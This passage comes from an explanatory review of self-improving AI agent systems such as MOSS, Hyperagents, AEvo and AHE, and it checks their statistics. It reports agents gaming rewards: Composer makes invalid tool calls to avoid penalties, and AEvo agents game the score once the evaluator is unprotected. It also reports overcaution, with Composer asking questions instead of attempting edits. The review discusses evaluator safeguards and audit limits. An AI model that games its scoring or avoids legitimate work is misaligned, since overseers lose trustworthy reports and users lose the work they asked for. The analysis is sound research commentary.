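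The agent also practised on the tasks that later tested it, so some of its skills may be specific to those tasks. The benchmark's checker gave no feedback during a run, but only lessons from runs it marked as successful were kept. The shop has no such checker and might learn that a refund answer was wrong only when a customer complained days later.

### MOSS and faults that text cannot reach

MetaClaw and PILOT do not change the control code. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MOSS* that such systems therefore cannot fix a whole class of faults. Editing instructions, skills or memory changes what the model reads, but not what the code does before a message reaches the model or after the model has answered. Such edits cannot repair code that sends a message to the wrong conversation, runs steps in the wrong order or corrupts a saved session.

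They add that a code change works whether or not the model follows instructions, and that its effect does not fade as advice accumulates in the model's input. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes changes to text that a model interprets from changes to tools, code and control logic.

MOSS starts from failures in use. It periodically scans the user's recent conversations and keeps the passages where the agent did badly, and the user can also flag a bad answer. By default, a batch closes once it holds eight passages. After the user starts the process, a fixed program takes the batch through seven stages and calls a coding agent, such as Claude Code, at each one:

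1. *Locate:* diagnose the failures without proposing a fix.
2. *Plan:* name the cause, the files to change and what to leave alone.
3. *Review the plan:* approve it, or send it back as misdirected or too narrow.
4. *Implement:* write the code.
5. *Review the code:* compare it with the plan.
6. *Evaluate:* build the new version, run it on the failed tasks several times in isolated copies of the system, and score the results.
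7. *Give a verdict:* the batch is fixed, more work is needed, or the fault lies beyond the model or the current architecture.

If the verdict is that the batch is fixed, MOSS notifies the user and waits for permission to install the new version. Installing it restarts the agent but keeps its saved conversations and memory. MOSS then checks every five seconds that the agent is running and responding to status requests. If the agent doesn't pass three checks in a row within 90 seconds, MOSS restores the old version.

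The only reported test of MOSS used OpenClaw with DeepSeek V3.2 on four benchmark tasks, made up of two problems in Chinese and English versions. One problem asked which support tickets had missed their deadlines, and the other asked which restocking jobs were failing and why. After one cycle, the average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61, where 0.75 is a pass. The English restocking task rose to 0.90, but the other three each averaged between 0.46 and 0.55. The failures came from the same four tasks used to measure the improvement, so the result shows that MOSS can repair the faults it is given, but not whether the agent improved more generally.

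The repair is also a poor example of fixing a fault that changes to text cannot fix. The agent had combined several lookups in one command, and the harness then muddled the results. MOSS added code that blocks such commands and code that gives the model a hint when results cover several items. An instruction to make the lookups separately might have done much the same. The hint is itself text, and it works only if the model follows it. The shop's courier tool would be a better test, because the date goes wrong after the model has written it correctly.

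### Wider reach and harder review

The repair added 177 lines of code across three files. The user can inspect the plans and code before approving a swap, but few people who chat with a personal assistant could judge that much of its control code, though most could judge a skill with instructions to back up files. The two reviews inside MOSS help, but they are done by a coding agent that may miss the same mistakes as the one that wrote the code.

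The new code also blocks bundled commands in tasks where they worked well. MOSS's trials replay only the failed batch, and its checks after the swap show only that the agent runs, not that its answers are right. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, points out that gains on failed tasks do not guarantee that the agent will still succeed at tasks it handled before.

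An operator could reasonably edit code only for failures where the model's output was correct and the code mishandled it, and could replay past successes alongside the failures. Under that rule, the courier tool would qualify for a code edit, but the stale refund record and most of the faults that MetaClaw repairs with a short skill would not.

### Two updates with real users

The reported results for MetaClaw, PILOT and MOSS come only from benchmarks or simulations, but the company Cursor has updated a model using live traffic. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions to the model's work. One cycle of collecting data, adjusting the weights, testing and releasing takes about five hours. This short cycle limits stale data, because nearly all the training data come from the version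 of the model being updated.

In a comparison on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, but the results come from people doing their own work.

Live training also exposed flaws in the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make an invalid one when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the second problem when monitoring showed a drop in edits, and changed the reward.

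*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that watches the user's screen and offers help unprompted. Coco faces a similar risk, because if it learned only from rejected offers, it could stop offering help and so stop receiving feedback. It therefore also looks for moments when it offered no help and the user then got stuck, repeated an operation or asked an AI for help. Coco can begin light updates after one minute of inactivity and leaves full updates for longer breaks. Both give way when the user needs the model.

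Ten people used Coco for a week while it revised its own instructions. Its score rose from 0.199 to 0.515 on a measure that combines helpful offers (*h*), unwelcome offers (*u*) and requests the user had to make unprompted (*r*):

score = 2*h* / (2*h* + *u* + *r*).

On the first day, six of the ten people had a score of zero because Coco made them no helpful offers, though all six later received some. But the score can rise even if the offers don't improve. Someone with two helpful offers, four unwelcome ones and four requests scores 4/12, or 0.33. If that person makes no requests the next day and nothing else changes, the score is 4/8, or 0.5. A group using Coco with its updates switched off would have shown how much of the rise came from learning.

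### The user's part in the decision

Updates can also pass from one user to another. In *SkillClaw* (2026), people use a shared set of skills by day. At night the system revises the skills in light of the day's work, validates them and sends the approved ones to everyone. These systems give users very different amounts of control:

| System | Who sets the timing | Whose data drive the change | What the user decides | Tested on |
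|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaClaw | The software, within hours and limits the user sets | That user's conversations | Whether to allow weight training, but not each update | Simulated workdays |
| PILOT | The supervisor, during a run | The agent's own runs | Whether to have it keep lessons, but not which | Benchmarks |
| MOSS | The user | That user's conversations | Whether to start, and whether to install the result | Four benchmark tasks, with automatic approval |
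| SkillClaw | A nightly schedule | Many users' sessions | Nothing about each update | Six simulated days |
| Coco | The software, when the user is idle | That user's screen activity and reactions | Whether to take part, and how to rate each offer | Ten people for a week |
| Composer | Cursor | Many users' reactions | Nothing about each update | Live users |

Only MOSS requires the user's approval before each change, but its test skipped that step, so nobody knows how often users would approve a change they should have refused. In MOSS, the user also owns the agent, but in the shop, customers would supply the conversations and the operator would approve the swap. The swap would cut off any customer talking to the agent at that moment.

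Asking users to approve every skill would soon become tiresome, and a quick, reversible edit may not need approval. Consent to data use is a separate matter. Coco keeps its screen observations on the user's computer, whereas MetaClaw's weight training submits each conversation turn as a training sample and has a second model, hosted by OpenAI by default, score it. A user might accept a new skill but object to this use of their conversations.

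*DelegateEval* (2026), which proposes ways to assess personal agents, recommends checking whether a system had permission to learn from its material and how it responds when someone withdraws that permission. Deleting the stored lesson may not be enough. In *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a report on a personal health assistant, researchers deleted a travel itinerary from the agent's memory and confirmed that it was gone. After the system had been idle for 11 minutes, the itinerary was back in memory because the agent had extracted it again from the original conversation, which had not been deleted. The system has a separate procedure for forgetting everything about a person, which also clears summaries and cancels pending background work, but the test did not cover it. MetaClaw and Coco do much of their learning during idle time, so when a user deletes something, the system has to remove it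 from the source conversations and any queued training data before the next idle period begins.

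## Changing the procedure that makes the updates

In most of the systems so far, the task agent changes while the procedure that changes it stays as its designers wrote it. Suppose the shop's meta-agent responds to each week's failures by adding a line to the instructions. After 20 weeks the instructions are 20 lines longer, and the courier tool still swaps the day and month. Repairing the tool would remove that one fault, but having the meta-agent read a tool's logs before it edits anything could help with every later fault in a tool. A bad change to the meta-agent would also affect every later update.

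### From proof to trial

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with a routine for dealing with the outside world and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the rewards and the program's own code. It looks for a proof that

E[future reward | make this rewrite now] > E[future reward | leave the code as it is].

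The machine rewrites its code only once it has such a proof. Leaving the code as it is includes the option of searching longer for something better, so the machine doesn't accept a small gain when it would do better to wait. The guarantee depends on the quality of the axioms. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove with the axioms, time and storage it has. In the shop, even a new refund record would need axioms that predict how customers behave.

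*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing. The system starts from one coding agent with a frozen model and two tools, for running commands and editing files. In each round, an agent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tests the new agent and adds it to an archive if it runs and can still edit code. Later rounds can branch from any agent in the archive. Over 80 rounds, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

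DGM cannot edit the human-written prompt that starts each change, which asks for "ONE detailed plan that would improve the agent's coding ability". The design also relies on rewriting an agent being a coding task, so an agent that scores better on the coding tests is probably better at rewriting itself. This link is weak outside coding, because an agent that learns to answer refund questions does not become better at editing software.

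### One program that can edit all of itself

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed the fixed prompt. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent and a meta-agent, and the meta-agent can edit the whole program, including its own code. The first version is deliberately simple. Its task agent makes one model call and returns the response. Its meta-agent has tools for running commands and editing files, the results of earlier tests, and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code.

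The system keeps an archive, as DGM does. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, and the parent writes a modified copy of itself. The system tests the copy and archives it if it runs, even if it doesn't outscore its parent. A low score only makes the copy less likely to be picked as a parent later, so an edit that brings no immediate gain can survive.

An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

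*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − *m*))) × 1 / (1 + *n*),

where *α* is its score, *m* the average of the three best scores in the archive and *n* the number of working copies it has already produced. With three hypothetical agents in the archive, *m* is 0.4 and the chances are:

| Score | Copies so far | First factor | Second factor | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 18% |
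| 0.5 | 0 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 5% |

The second agent is slightly weaker than the first but four times as likely to become a parent, because nobody has tried building on it yet.

Zhang and colleagues draw the boundary of the mutable scope as follows:

- *Open to edits, in both the task agent and the meta-agent:* prompts, the parsing of outputs, tools, memory and logging, error handling, control flow, and the number and arrangement of model calls and retries.
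- *Fixed:* the evaluator, the task data, the underlying model, the number of rounds, the time limit for each round, and the rule for choosing parents (which one experiment opened).

### Results on papers and robots

In the main experiment, hyperagents worked on two jobs at once. One was to read machine-learning papers and predict whether a conference had accepted them. The other was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, and in the final test it had to raise its torso as high as possible. Each version of the system ran five times for 100 rounds. The table gives median test scores with 95% intervals:

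| Version | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Frozen meta-agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM customized by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The initial agent scored zero on paper review because it had no code for putting its decision in the required form, so every answer counted as wrong. One later agent accepted 99% of papers and scored 0.49, which suggests that an agent that formatted its answers correctly but had no judgement would score about 0.5. The gain from better judgement is therefore closer to 0.2 than to 0.7. A human-written reviewer program from an earlier project scored 0.630.

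The formatting failure also makes the frozen meta-agent look worse. With decisions split about evenly, a score of zero almost certainly means the answers were unreadable, so most of its runs probably never fixed a problem that an engineer could fix in minutes. Unreadable reviews could also hold back work on the robot, because an agent that failed a short preliminary test in either job got zero for the remaining training tasks in both.

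The hand-customized DGM is the harder comparison, because its designers had rewritten the fixed prompt for the new jobs. Hyperagents scored higher on both, but not by a statistically significant margin. On Polyglot, where DGM's assumption holds, hyperagents' score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, below DGM's 30.7%. The clearest benefit of hyperagents is that nobody had to rewrite the prompt for each new kind of work.

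### Checking the significance test

Zhang and colleagues report *p* < 0.05 for Hyperagents against the frozen meta-agent, the version without an archive and the original DGM. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired results. If the five runs form five pairs, an exact two-sided test cannot produce such a value. Even when all five differences point the same way, the result is

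*p* = 2 / 2⁵ = 0.0625.

A one-sided test could give a p-value of 0.031, and a common approximation gives 0.043, so with five pairs the claim depends on the form of the test. Pairing is also hard to justify, because the third run of one version has no special connection to the third run of another.

A test for unpaired runs supports the finding more firmly. With five runs, a 95% bootstrap interval for the median stretches from the lowest run to the highest. The Hyperagents intervals in the table don't overlap with those of the three versions, so every Hyperagents run beat every run of those versions on both jobs. There are 252 ways to divide ten results into two groups of five, and only two put the five highest results in one group, so an exact two-sided rank-sum test gives *p* = 2/252, or about 0.008. The intervals for Hyperagents and the hand-customized DGM overlap on both jobs.

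### Measuring the improver separately

A better final score may come from a better improver or from a lucky series of edits. To measure the improver alone, Zhang and colleagues define improvement@*k*. They freeze a meta-agent *M*, give it a starting task agent *A*, and let it produce up to *k* new task agents from *A* and its descendants. If *A*\* is the one that does best on validation tasks, then

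imp@*k* = *J*(*A*\*) − *J*(*A*),

where *J* is the score on test tasks.

They took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs, choosing those whose descendants had improved most, and moved it to a new job: grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. To find out which half carried the benefit, they also transferred the task agent and the meta-agent separately. With *k* = 50, the gains were:

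| Transferred | Gain in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta-agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The meta-agent accounts for nearly all of the benefit. Agents from the hand-customized DGM had a median gain of zero when moved to the same task. This is the study's best evidence that the meta-agent itself improved, and that what it learned was not specific to papers or robots.

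The transferred meta-agents had written useful tools for themselves, such as a record of scores across versions and a memory of which changes had worked. One had added a check for lopsided predictions, which caught the reviewer that accepted 99% of papers. Accuracy rose from 49% to 63% after the correction. But the initial grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the 0.62 may reflect a habit of putting answers in a readable format, which is valuable but much narrower than a general skill at improving agents. When a transferred meta-agent instead started from a good hand-written grader, 200 rounds raised the test score from 0.670 to 0.700.

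### Choosing its own parents, and the safety discussion

In a further trial, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents edit the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. In all five runs, the agents soon wrote versions of a classic rule that adds a bonus to the scores of agents that have rarely been chosen. Averaged over papers and robots, the median test score was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the designers' rule. None of the differences was significant. The agents' rules grew complicated, and the agents did not settle on one good strategy. The search uses the newest agent's rule to choose the next parents for the whole archive, so one bad edit can misdirect it even if the agent that made the edit scores poorly.

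In the experiments, the researchers ran the agents' code in containers with limited computing resources and no general internet access, logged every prompt and edit, and withheld the test tasks. They acknowledge that withholding the tests does not stop an agent from gaming the training score, and they think such safeguards may become harder to maintain as self-improving systems grow more capable. They also warn that a system could change faster than people can audit it, and that agents may amplify biases in their data. For example, the paper-reviewing agent learns to reproduce past decisions, whether or not they were fair.

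### Training the update policy before release

An operator may not want the improver to change while customers depend on the agent. *Meta-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the improver beforehand and then freezes it. The task agent attempts the same task several times, always from the same starting point. After each attempt, the improver, called the meta-agent, reads the record and rewrites the task agent's instructions. Training changes only the meta-prompt, the text that the meta-agent follows.

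The score of a session gives later attempts more weight:

score = Σₖ *k* *J*ₖ / Σₖ *k* *J*ₘₐₓ,

where *J*ₖ is the result of attempt *k* and *J*ₘₐₓ the best possible result. If the best possible result is 1, results of 0, 0.5 and 1 give 4/6, or 0.67. The same results in reverse order give 2/6, or 0.33, although the plain average is 0.5 both times.

In each round of training, a model studies one session and separates facts about that task from flaws in the way the meta-agent gave advice. It then drafts a new meta-prompt. The acceptance rule keeps the draft if the average over the validation tasks of

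(score with the draft − score with the current text) / σ

is above zero, where σ is the spread of past scores on that task. Dividing by σ stops tasks whose scores swing widely from dominating the decision.

| Tasks | Untrained meta-prompt | Best rival method | META-TTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text games from training | 0.215 | 0.323 | 0.396 |
| New text games | 0.286 | 0.325 | 0.414 |
| New tasks on familiar websites | 0.567 | 0.619 | 0.693 |
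| New websites | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.766 |
| Airline customer service | 0.633 | 0.650 | 0.717 |
| Retail customer service | 0.558 | 0.633 | 0.700 |
| Telecom customer service (new field) | 0.433 | 0.525 | 0.583 |

The first column of scores is the fairest comparison because that version uses the same models and structure without the training. The trained texts improved the score in every row, including rows for fields not used in training. Training cost about $30 to $70 per benchmark in model fees. The trained texts include an instruction for the meta-agent to work out whether the agent ignored its advice or the advice was wrong.

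The shop could read such a text before release and test it like any other set of instructions. But its customers don't repeat the same request several times from the same starting point, so the agent would get less practice than in these tests. The trained policy can also change only the instructions, so it couldn't fix the broken courier tool.

### Editing the search instead of the candidates

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agentic Evolution*, separate the search for better programs from the decision about how to search. In their system, AEvo, one process produces candidate programs and a meta-agent edits that process. The meta-agent might change the rule for picking which candidate to build on, the feedback the process receives, or the notes and tools of a coding agent that runs the search. It also sets how long the edited process will run. That process then runs for several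 rounds before the meta-agent steps in again.

One search for an agent that solves visual puzzles began with a simple procedure that rewrote the best candidate so far. A meta-agent first changed the procedure to sample several attempts and score them, then fixed a parsing error that had blocked feedback, and later allowed more rounds of revision. When progress stalled, it discarded old feedback and asked for more varied attempts, which produced a stronger candidate. Its next two changes made the results worse.

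On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, AEvo averaged 53.8%, while DGM and another system tied for second at 44.3%. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, AEvo averaged 47.0%, compared with 36.0% for the best rival. But each round of AEvo cost about three times as much as a round of its rivals, and the comparison did not give the systems equal budgets.

Zhang and colleagues also compared AEvo directly with Hyperagents. One task was to speed up a program for a simulated processor. The table shows the number of processor cycles in the best of three runs, where fewer is better:

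| System | With Claude Opus 4.7 | With GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve (fixed search procedure) | 2,411 | 2,464 |
| Hyperagents | 7,086 | 3,015 |
| Coding agent alone | 1,615 | 1,667 |
| AEvo, editing a search procedure | 1,803 | Not reported |
| AEvo, directing a coding agent | 1,519 | 1,138 |

Hyperagents did worse than a system with a fixed procedure, so being free to edit the improver doesn't guarantee a better search. On a second task, a problem in mathematical analysis, Hyperagents did slightly better than OpenEvolve. Much of AEvo's lead in the last row comes from the coding agents it directs, which beat both OpenEvolve and Hyperagents on their own. AEvo cut the cycles by a further 6% with Claude and 32% with GPT-5.4.

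In AEvo, agents can submit candidates but cannot inspect the evaluator or write scores. When the researchers removed this protection and the surrounding record-keeping, agents in two of three runs gamed the score and produced no valid result. The third run reached 1,167 cycles, close to the full system's best, so the protected design did more to keep results valid than to lower the cycle count.

### Changing skills quickly and the procedure slowly

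Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MetaSkill-Evolve*, put the two kinds of change on different schedules. The agent's skill can change in every round. The procedure for improving it consists of five text files, and these change only every second round. Each file guides one step:

1. diagnose a failure;
2. find useful lessons from earlier attempts;
3. decide how many new versions to try;
4. propose an edit;
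5. write the edit and check that the files changed.

In each round, the system takes the worst result from a batch of training tasks and works through these steps. Only versions that score higher than their parent on validation tasks can become parents later. Every second round, the system calculates how much its recent edits have helped:

*P* = average of (score of new version − score of its parent).

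The system then writes up this recent history as if it were one failed task and runs the same five steps on the five files themselves. The delay makes a single odd failure less likely to change the whole procedure. *P* also influences which version the system builds on next, so the system can choose a mediocre skill whose descendants keep improving.

With Gemma-4 31B as the model, test accuracy was:

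| Version | Office documents | Web search questions | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 31.78 | 29.17 | 92.31 |
| Hand-written skill | 36.09 | 29.41 | 90.38 |
| Only the skill changes | 48.94 | 37.21 | 92.31 |
| Skill and procedure change | 55.32 | 45.26 | 94.23 |

Wang and colleagues credit the difference between the last two rows to changes in the procedure. But with the procedure fixed, the system could try only one new version per round and could not use lessons from other branches, which may explain part of the gap. The household percentages are consistent with a test of 52 episodes, in which case that gain would be a single episode.

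Another experiment in the same study casts more doubt on the size of the gain. The main results come from five rounds with two updates to the procedure. A run with six rounds and three updates scored 48.94 on office documents, the same as the version whose procedure never changed. Extending the search to 12 and 24 rounds, still with three updates, lowered accuracy to 41.35 and 39.84. The researchers attribute the decline to an outdated procedure. But these runs were also longer, so the skill may instead have fitted too closely to the tasks used in the search.

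MetaSkill-Evolve can rewrite the guidance for each step but not add, remove or reorder steps. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) relax this limit by writing the whole procedure as one skill, which an agent can revise by following the skill itself. They train this skill on several improvement tasks, reward it for the average gain it produces, and then use it to improve other skills. On 83 tasks, the resulting skills had a pass rate of 60.7%, compared with 55.9% when the procedure stayed as first written and 56.4% for skills written by people. Improving the procedure thus added 4.8 points, or about four tasks.

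### What the designers keep

| System | What can change in the improver | When it changes | What the designers fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | The agent's code | Every round | The prompt that asks for a plan, archive rules, tests, model |
| Hyperagents | All the meta-agent's code | Every round | Evaluator, tasks, model, number of rounds, usually the choice of parents |
| META-TTL | The meta-prompt | Before release | Training tasks, acceptance rule, models, a scope limited to instructions |
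| AEvo | The search procedure, or the notes and tools of the agent that searches | Between stretches of search | Evaluator, records, the meta-agent |
| MetaSkill-Evolve | Guidance for five steps | Every second round | The steps and their order, the schedule, scoring, model |
| Skill∞ | The whole written procedure | Before reuse on new skills | Scoring, search budget, model |

In every case the designers keep control of the scoring. In AEvo they also keep the meta-agent fixed, so the system can't improve its own top-level improver. Hyperagents removes that limit by letting the meta-agent edit itself, but this leaves a larger mutable scope to review. Skill∞ lets an agent rewrite even the instructions for reviewing its changes, though a separate reviewer has to confirm that each new version still includes a review.

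For the shop, META-TTL gives the operator the most control, because the improver stops changing before the first customer arrives. With MetaSkill-Evolve, a person could approve the five files every second round and leave the smaller skill edits to the tests. With Hyperagents, a single edit can change both the answers customers get and the way the system makes its next edit, so it is harder to approve the two kinds of change separately.

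### Gains that level off

Improvement accelerates if each better improver makes the next gain larger or faster. Let *gₙ* be the gain that version *n* of a meta-agent achieves from the same starting agent with the same budget. If *g*₁ > *g*₀, the improver got better. Improvement is accelerating only if the increases in *gₙ* from one version to the next also grow, or at least take less and less time.

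The transfer experiment in *Hyperagents* compares an initial meta-agent with a later one, so it shows improvement but not how the rate of improvement changed over time. The longer runs suggest a plateau. With the transferred meta-agent frozen, the mathematics grader reached a median score of 0.630 after 50 rounds. When the meta-agent could keep improving itself, the grader reached 0.640 after 200 rounds, or one more correct grade in 100. Hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610 in 200 rounds, so the transferred meta-agents mainly reached a similar level sooner. Zhang and colleagues report that progress levels off within a few hundred rounds and state that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

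AEvo's improvement also slowed. Its best run cut the processor task to 1,138 cycles in the first 100 rounds and to 1,121 in the next 100. This is partly because both systems use frozen models, which limit what harness edits can achieve, and fixed tasks, where a maximum score of 100% can limit measurable progress.

Rounds are also a poor measure of speed. An evolved hyperagent can make more model calls per round than its ancestors, so a larger gain per round may just reflect more computation. A 100-round run uses about 84 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), 51 million of them for evaluation. Because evaluation uses so many tokens, there is reason to predict an edit's outcome before testing it, as one extension of Hyperagents does.

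Researchers could test acceleration directly by saving the meta-agent at many points in one long run and giving each saved version the same starting agent and token budget, along with a fresh set of tasks. RSIFlow came closest to this with its five successive meta-agents, and almost all of their gain on code came in one step.

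## Testing an update before keeping it

Designers controlled the scoring in all the systems in the last section. The scoring matters because the acceptance rule uses it to determine which of the meta-agent's proposals become part of the agent.

### How the evaluator shapes the agent

Suppose the shop's meta-agent proposes two new instructions, a generous one that grants any refund a customer asks for and a strict one that refuses every borderline claim. The rule will probably keep the generous instruction if the evaluator measures customer satisfaction, but it will keep the strict one if the evaluator measures the cost of refunds. The proposals are the same in both cases, so whoever wrote the evaluator has largely decided what kind of agent the shop gets, although the evaluator can only select among the changes it receives. The evaluator also protects safety only if somebody includes a test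 for it.

The mix of test tasks also affects which version of an agent scores best. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes AHE, a system that improves a coding agent's harness on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. The finished harness solved 88.2% of the 55 medium-difficulty tasks and 53.3% of the 30 hard ones. The original agent with only AHE's long-term memory added solved 83.6% and 63.3%. The finished harness has the better overall average, but an operator whose users mostly bring hard tasks might prefer the memory-only version.

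A meta-agent that could edit the evaluator could raise its score without improving anything, so AHE makes the scoring program, the records of runs and the model's settings read-only. The answers also need protection. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) found that a benchmark setup used for self-improving agents had left solutions exposed.

### How often a useless change passes

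In RSIFlow, Zhang and colleagues keep an update if it does any better than the current agent (the parent) on a batch of 600 tasks. They run five rounds, with at most two tries in each.

Suppose that every candidate is worthless, meaning exactly as good as its parent. The scores will still differ by luck. If the parent's score and the two candidates' scores are independent draws and never tie, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest. The parent comes out on top one time in three, so at least one candidate beats it with probability 2/3. Over five rounds, the rule would keep 5 × 2/3, or about 3.3, useless changes. (Two separate coin tosses would give 3/4 per round, but here both candidates face the same parent score, and a lucky parent is hard for either to beat.)

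The size of the luck depends on the number of tasks. If both agents solve half of their tasks, and their results are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 600 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 600) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 points.

A candidate update that has no effect on performance but wins its first comparison will appear 2.3 points better on average. One that lowers the score by one point would still win a single comparison about 36% of the time. In RSIFlow, such errors can also mislead the meta-agent, which uses its records of what worked to guide later updates.

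### Pairs, margins and fresh tasks

A paired comparison gives both agents the same tasks and looks at the results that change. If the candidate fixes *f* tasks and breaks *b* out of *n*, its gain is (*f* − *b*) / *n*. When the change has no real effect, the standard error of that gain is roughly

√(*f* + *b*) / *n*.

If 60 of the 600 results change, the error is √60 / 600, or 1.3 points. If every result were a coin toss, about 300 would change and the error would be 2.9 points again, so pairing helps only when an agent's results are fairly repeatable. RSIFlow already compares parent and candidates on the same batch. But pairing makes lucky wins smaller without making them much rarer, because a candidate that is no better than its parent still comes out ahead nearly half the time.

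Requiring a minimum gain lets fewer useless changes through. If a candidate had to gain at least two standard errors, here 2.6 points or 16 tasks, a useless one would pass only about 2% of the time. Ten tries would then let through about 0.2 useless changes on average, instead of 3.3. But a real gain of one point would pass only about one time in nine. To detect such small gains, an operator needs more tasks, and halving the standard error takes four times as many.

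Requiring an update to win by a margin does not help when the test tasks differ from the work that matters. RSIFlow's submission check gained 7 points on its training batch, but scores then fell on the separate test benchmarks. That gain was about three standard errors even without pairing, so the submission check would have met the margin requirement.

If designers scored 11 equally good versions of an agent on 600 tasks, and each had a true success rate of 50%, the best score would be about 53% by luck. RSIFlow draws a new batch of tasks each round and scores the parent on it again, so a lucky score does not carry over. Within a round, though, the meta-agent reads the failures on a batch, writes an edit and tests it on that same batch, so an edit can pass just because it suits those 600 tasks.

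Zhang and colleagues took the final scores from the test benchmarks, which were not used to choose updates. They also compared the training and test tasks and found no matching identifiers or prompts. Lucky training scores therefore do not inflate the finished agent's reported results, although the agent may still contain useless changes.

### One evaluator for two kinds of update

In SIA, harness edits and weight training both aim to raise the score from one fixed evaluator. The harness edits favour whatever suits the current weights, and the weights train on runs through a harness that will later change. Hebbar and colleagues warn that even when every individual comparison is accurate, the process can settle on a harness and a set of weights where changing either one alone can't raise the score, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Such a pair may score well but break when either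 part changes.

The shop's date fault is a simple case:

| | Tool swaps day and month | Tool leaves the date alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the date correctly | Booking fails | Booking succeeds |
| Model swaps day and month | Booking succeeds | Booking fails |

Once training has taught the model to compensate for the faulty tool, a rule that tests one change at a time would reject a repair to the tool. It would also reject retraining the model to write dates correctly, so the operator has to test both changes together.

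The evaluator in this example measures the right thing. If it checked only whether the courier accepted the booking, it would also pass dates that were valid but wrong, and both kinds of update could come to rely on wrong dates passing. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target.

Hebbar and colleagues argue that this danger exists but don't test for it. HarnessForge scored lower when harnesses and weights were mismatched, which shows that the parts can come to depend on each other, but not that they exploited the evaluator. To check for exploitation, researchers could score the final pair with a second evaluator that neither kind of update had used. They could also replace each part in turn and measure how much the score drops.

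### Predictions that the next test checks

When a meta-agent makes several edits in one round, the total score does not show which of them helped. Lin and colleagues therefore require a prediction with every edit. AHE starts from an agent with one tool, for running commands, and keeps the model fixed. Each round has four main steps:

1. The agent attempts every task at least twice.
2. The system compares the results with the predictions attached to the previous edits, and reverts edits that did not work.
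3. Another agent studies the records and reports why each task succeeded or failed.
4. The meta-agent edits the harness and writes down, for each edit, the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks it should fix and the tasks it might break.

Over ten rounds, the success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for Codex, a harness designed by people. But the final score is the best from a single campaign, and it was measured on the same 89 tasks that guided the edits. The percentages are consistent with two attempts per task. If each attempt independently had a 70% chance of success, the best of ten equally good versions would average about 75%. Some of the gain is therefore probably luck, though this calculation overstates how much, because an agent passes or fails many tasks consistently.

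A test on 500 software repair tasks from another benchmark is more informative. The finished harness solved 75.6% of them and the original 75.2%, a difference of two tasks, though the finished harness processed 12% less text. On the original 89 tasks, it also raised scores by 2.3 to 10.1 points with three other models and with two other settings of the original model. Those results show that the harness can help other models, but not that it helps with new tasks.

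The meta-agent's predictions were better than chance but not accurate. About 34% of the fixes it predicted occurred, and it predicted 51% of the fixes that did occur. Lin and colleagues compare the 34% with 6.5% for random guesses, but those guesses appear to be drawn from all 89 tasks, including those the agent already solved. Random guesses among only the failing tasks would be right perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the time, which makes the meta-agent's advantage much smaller. It predicted only 11% of the tasks that its edits broke. An acceptance rule therefore has to require retesting tasks the agent solved before, because the meta-agent can't be relied on to list the risks.

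Edits also need to be tested together. When researchers added AHE's memory, tools and middleware (code that runs around the model's calls) to the original agent separately, the gains summed to 11.1 points. The complete harness gained only 7.3 points, partly because several parts made the agent repeat the same checks.

### Forecasts before the test

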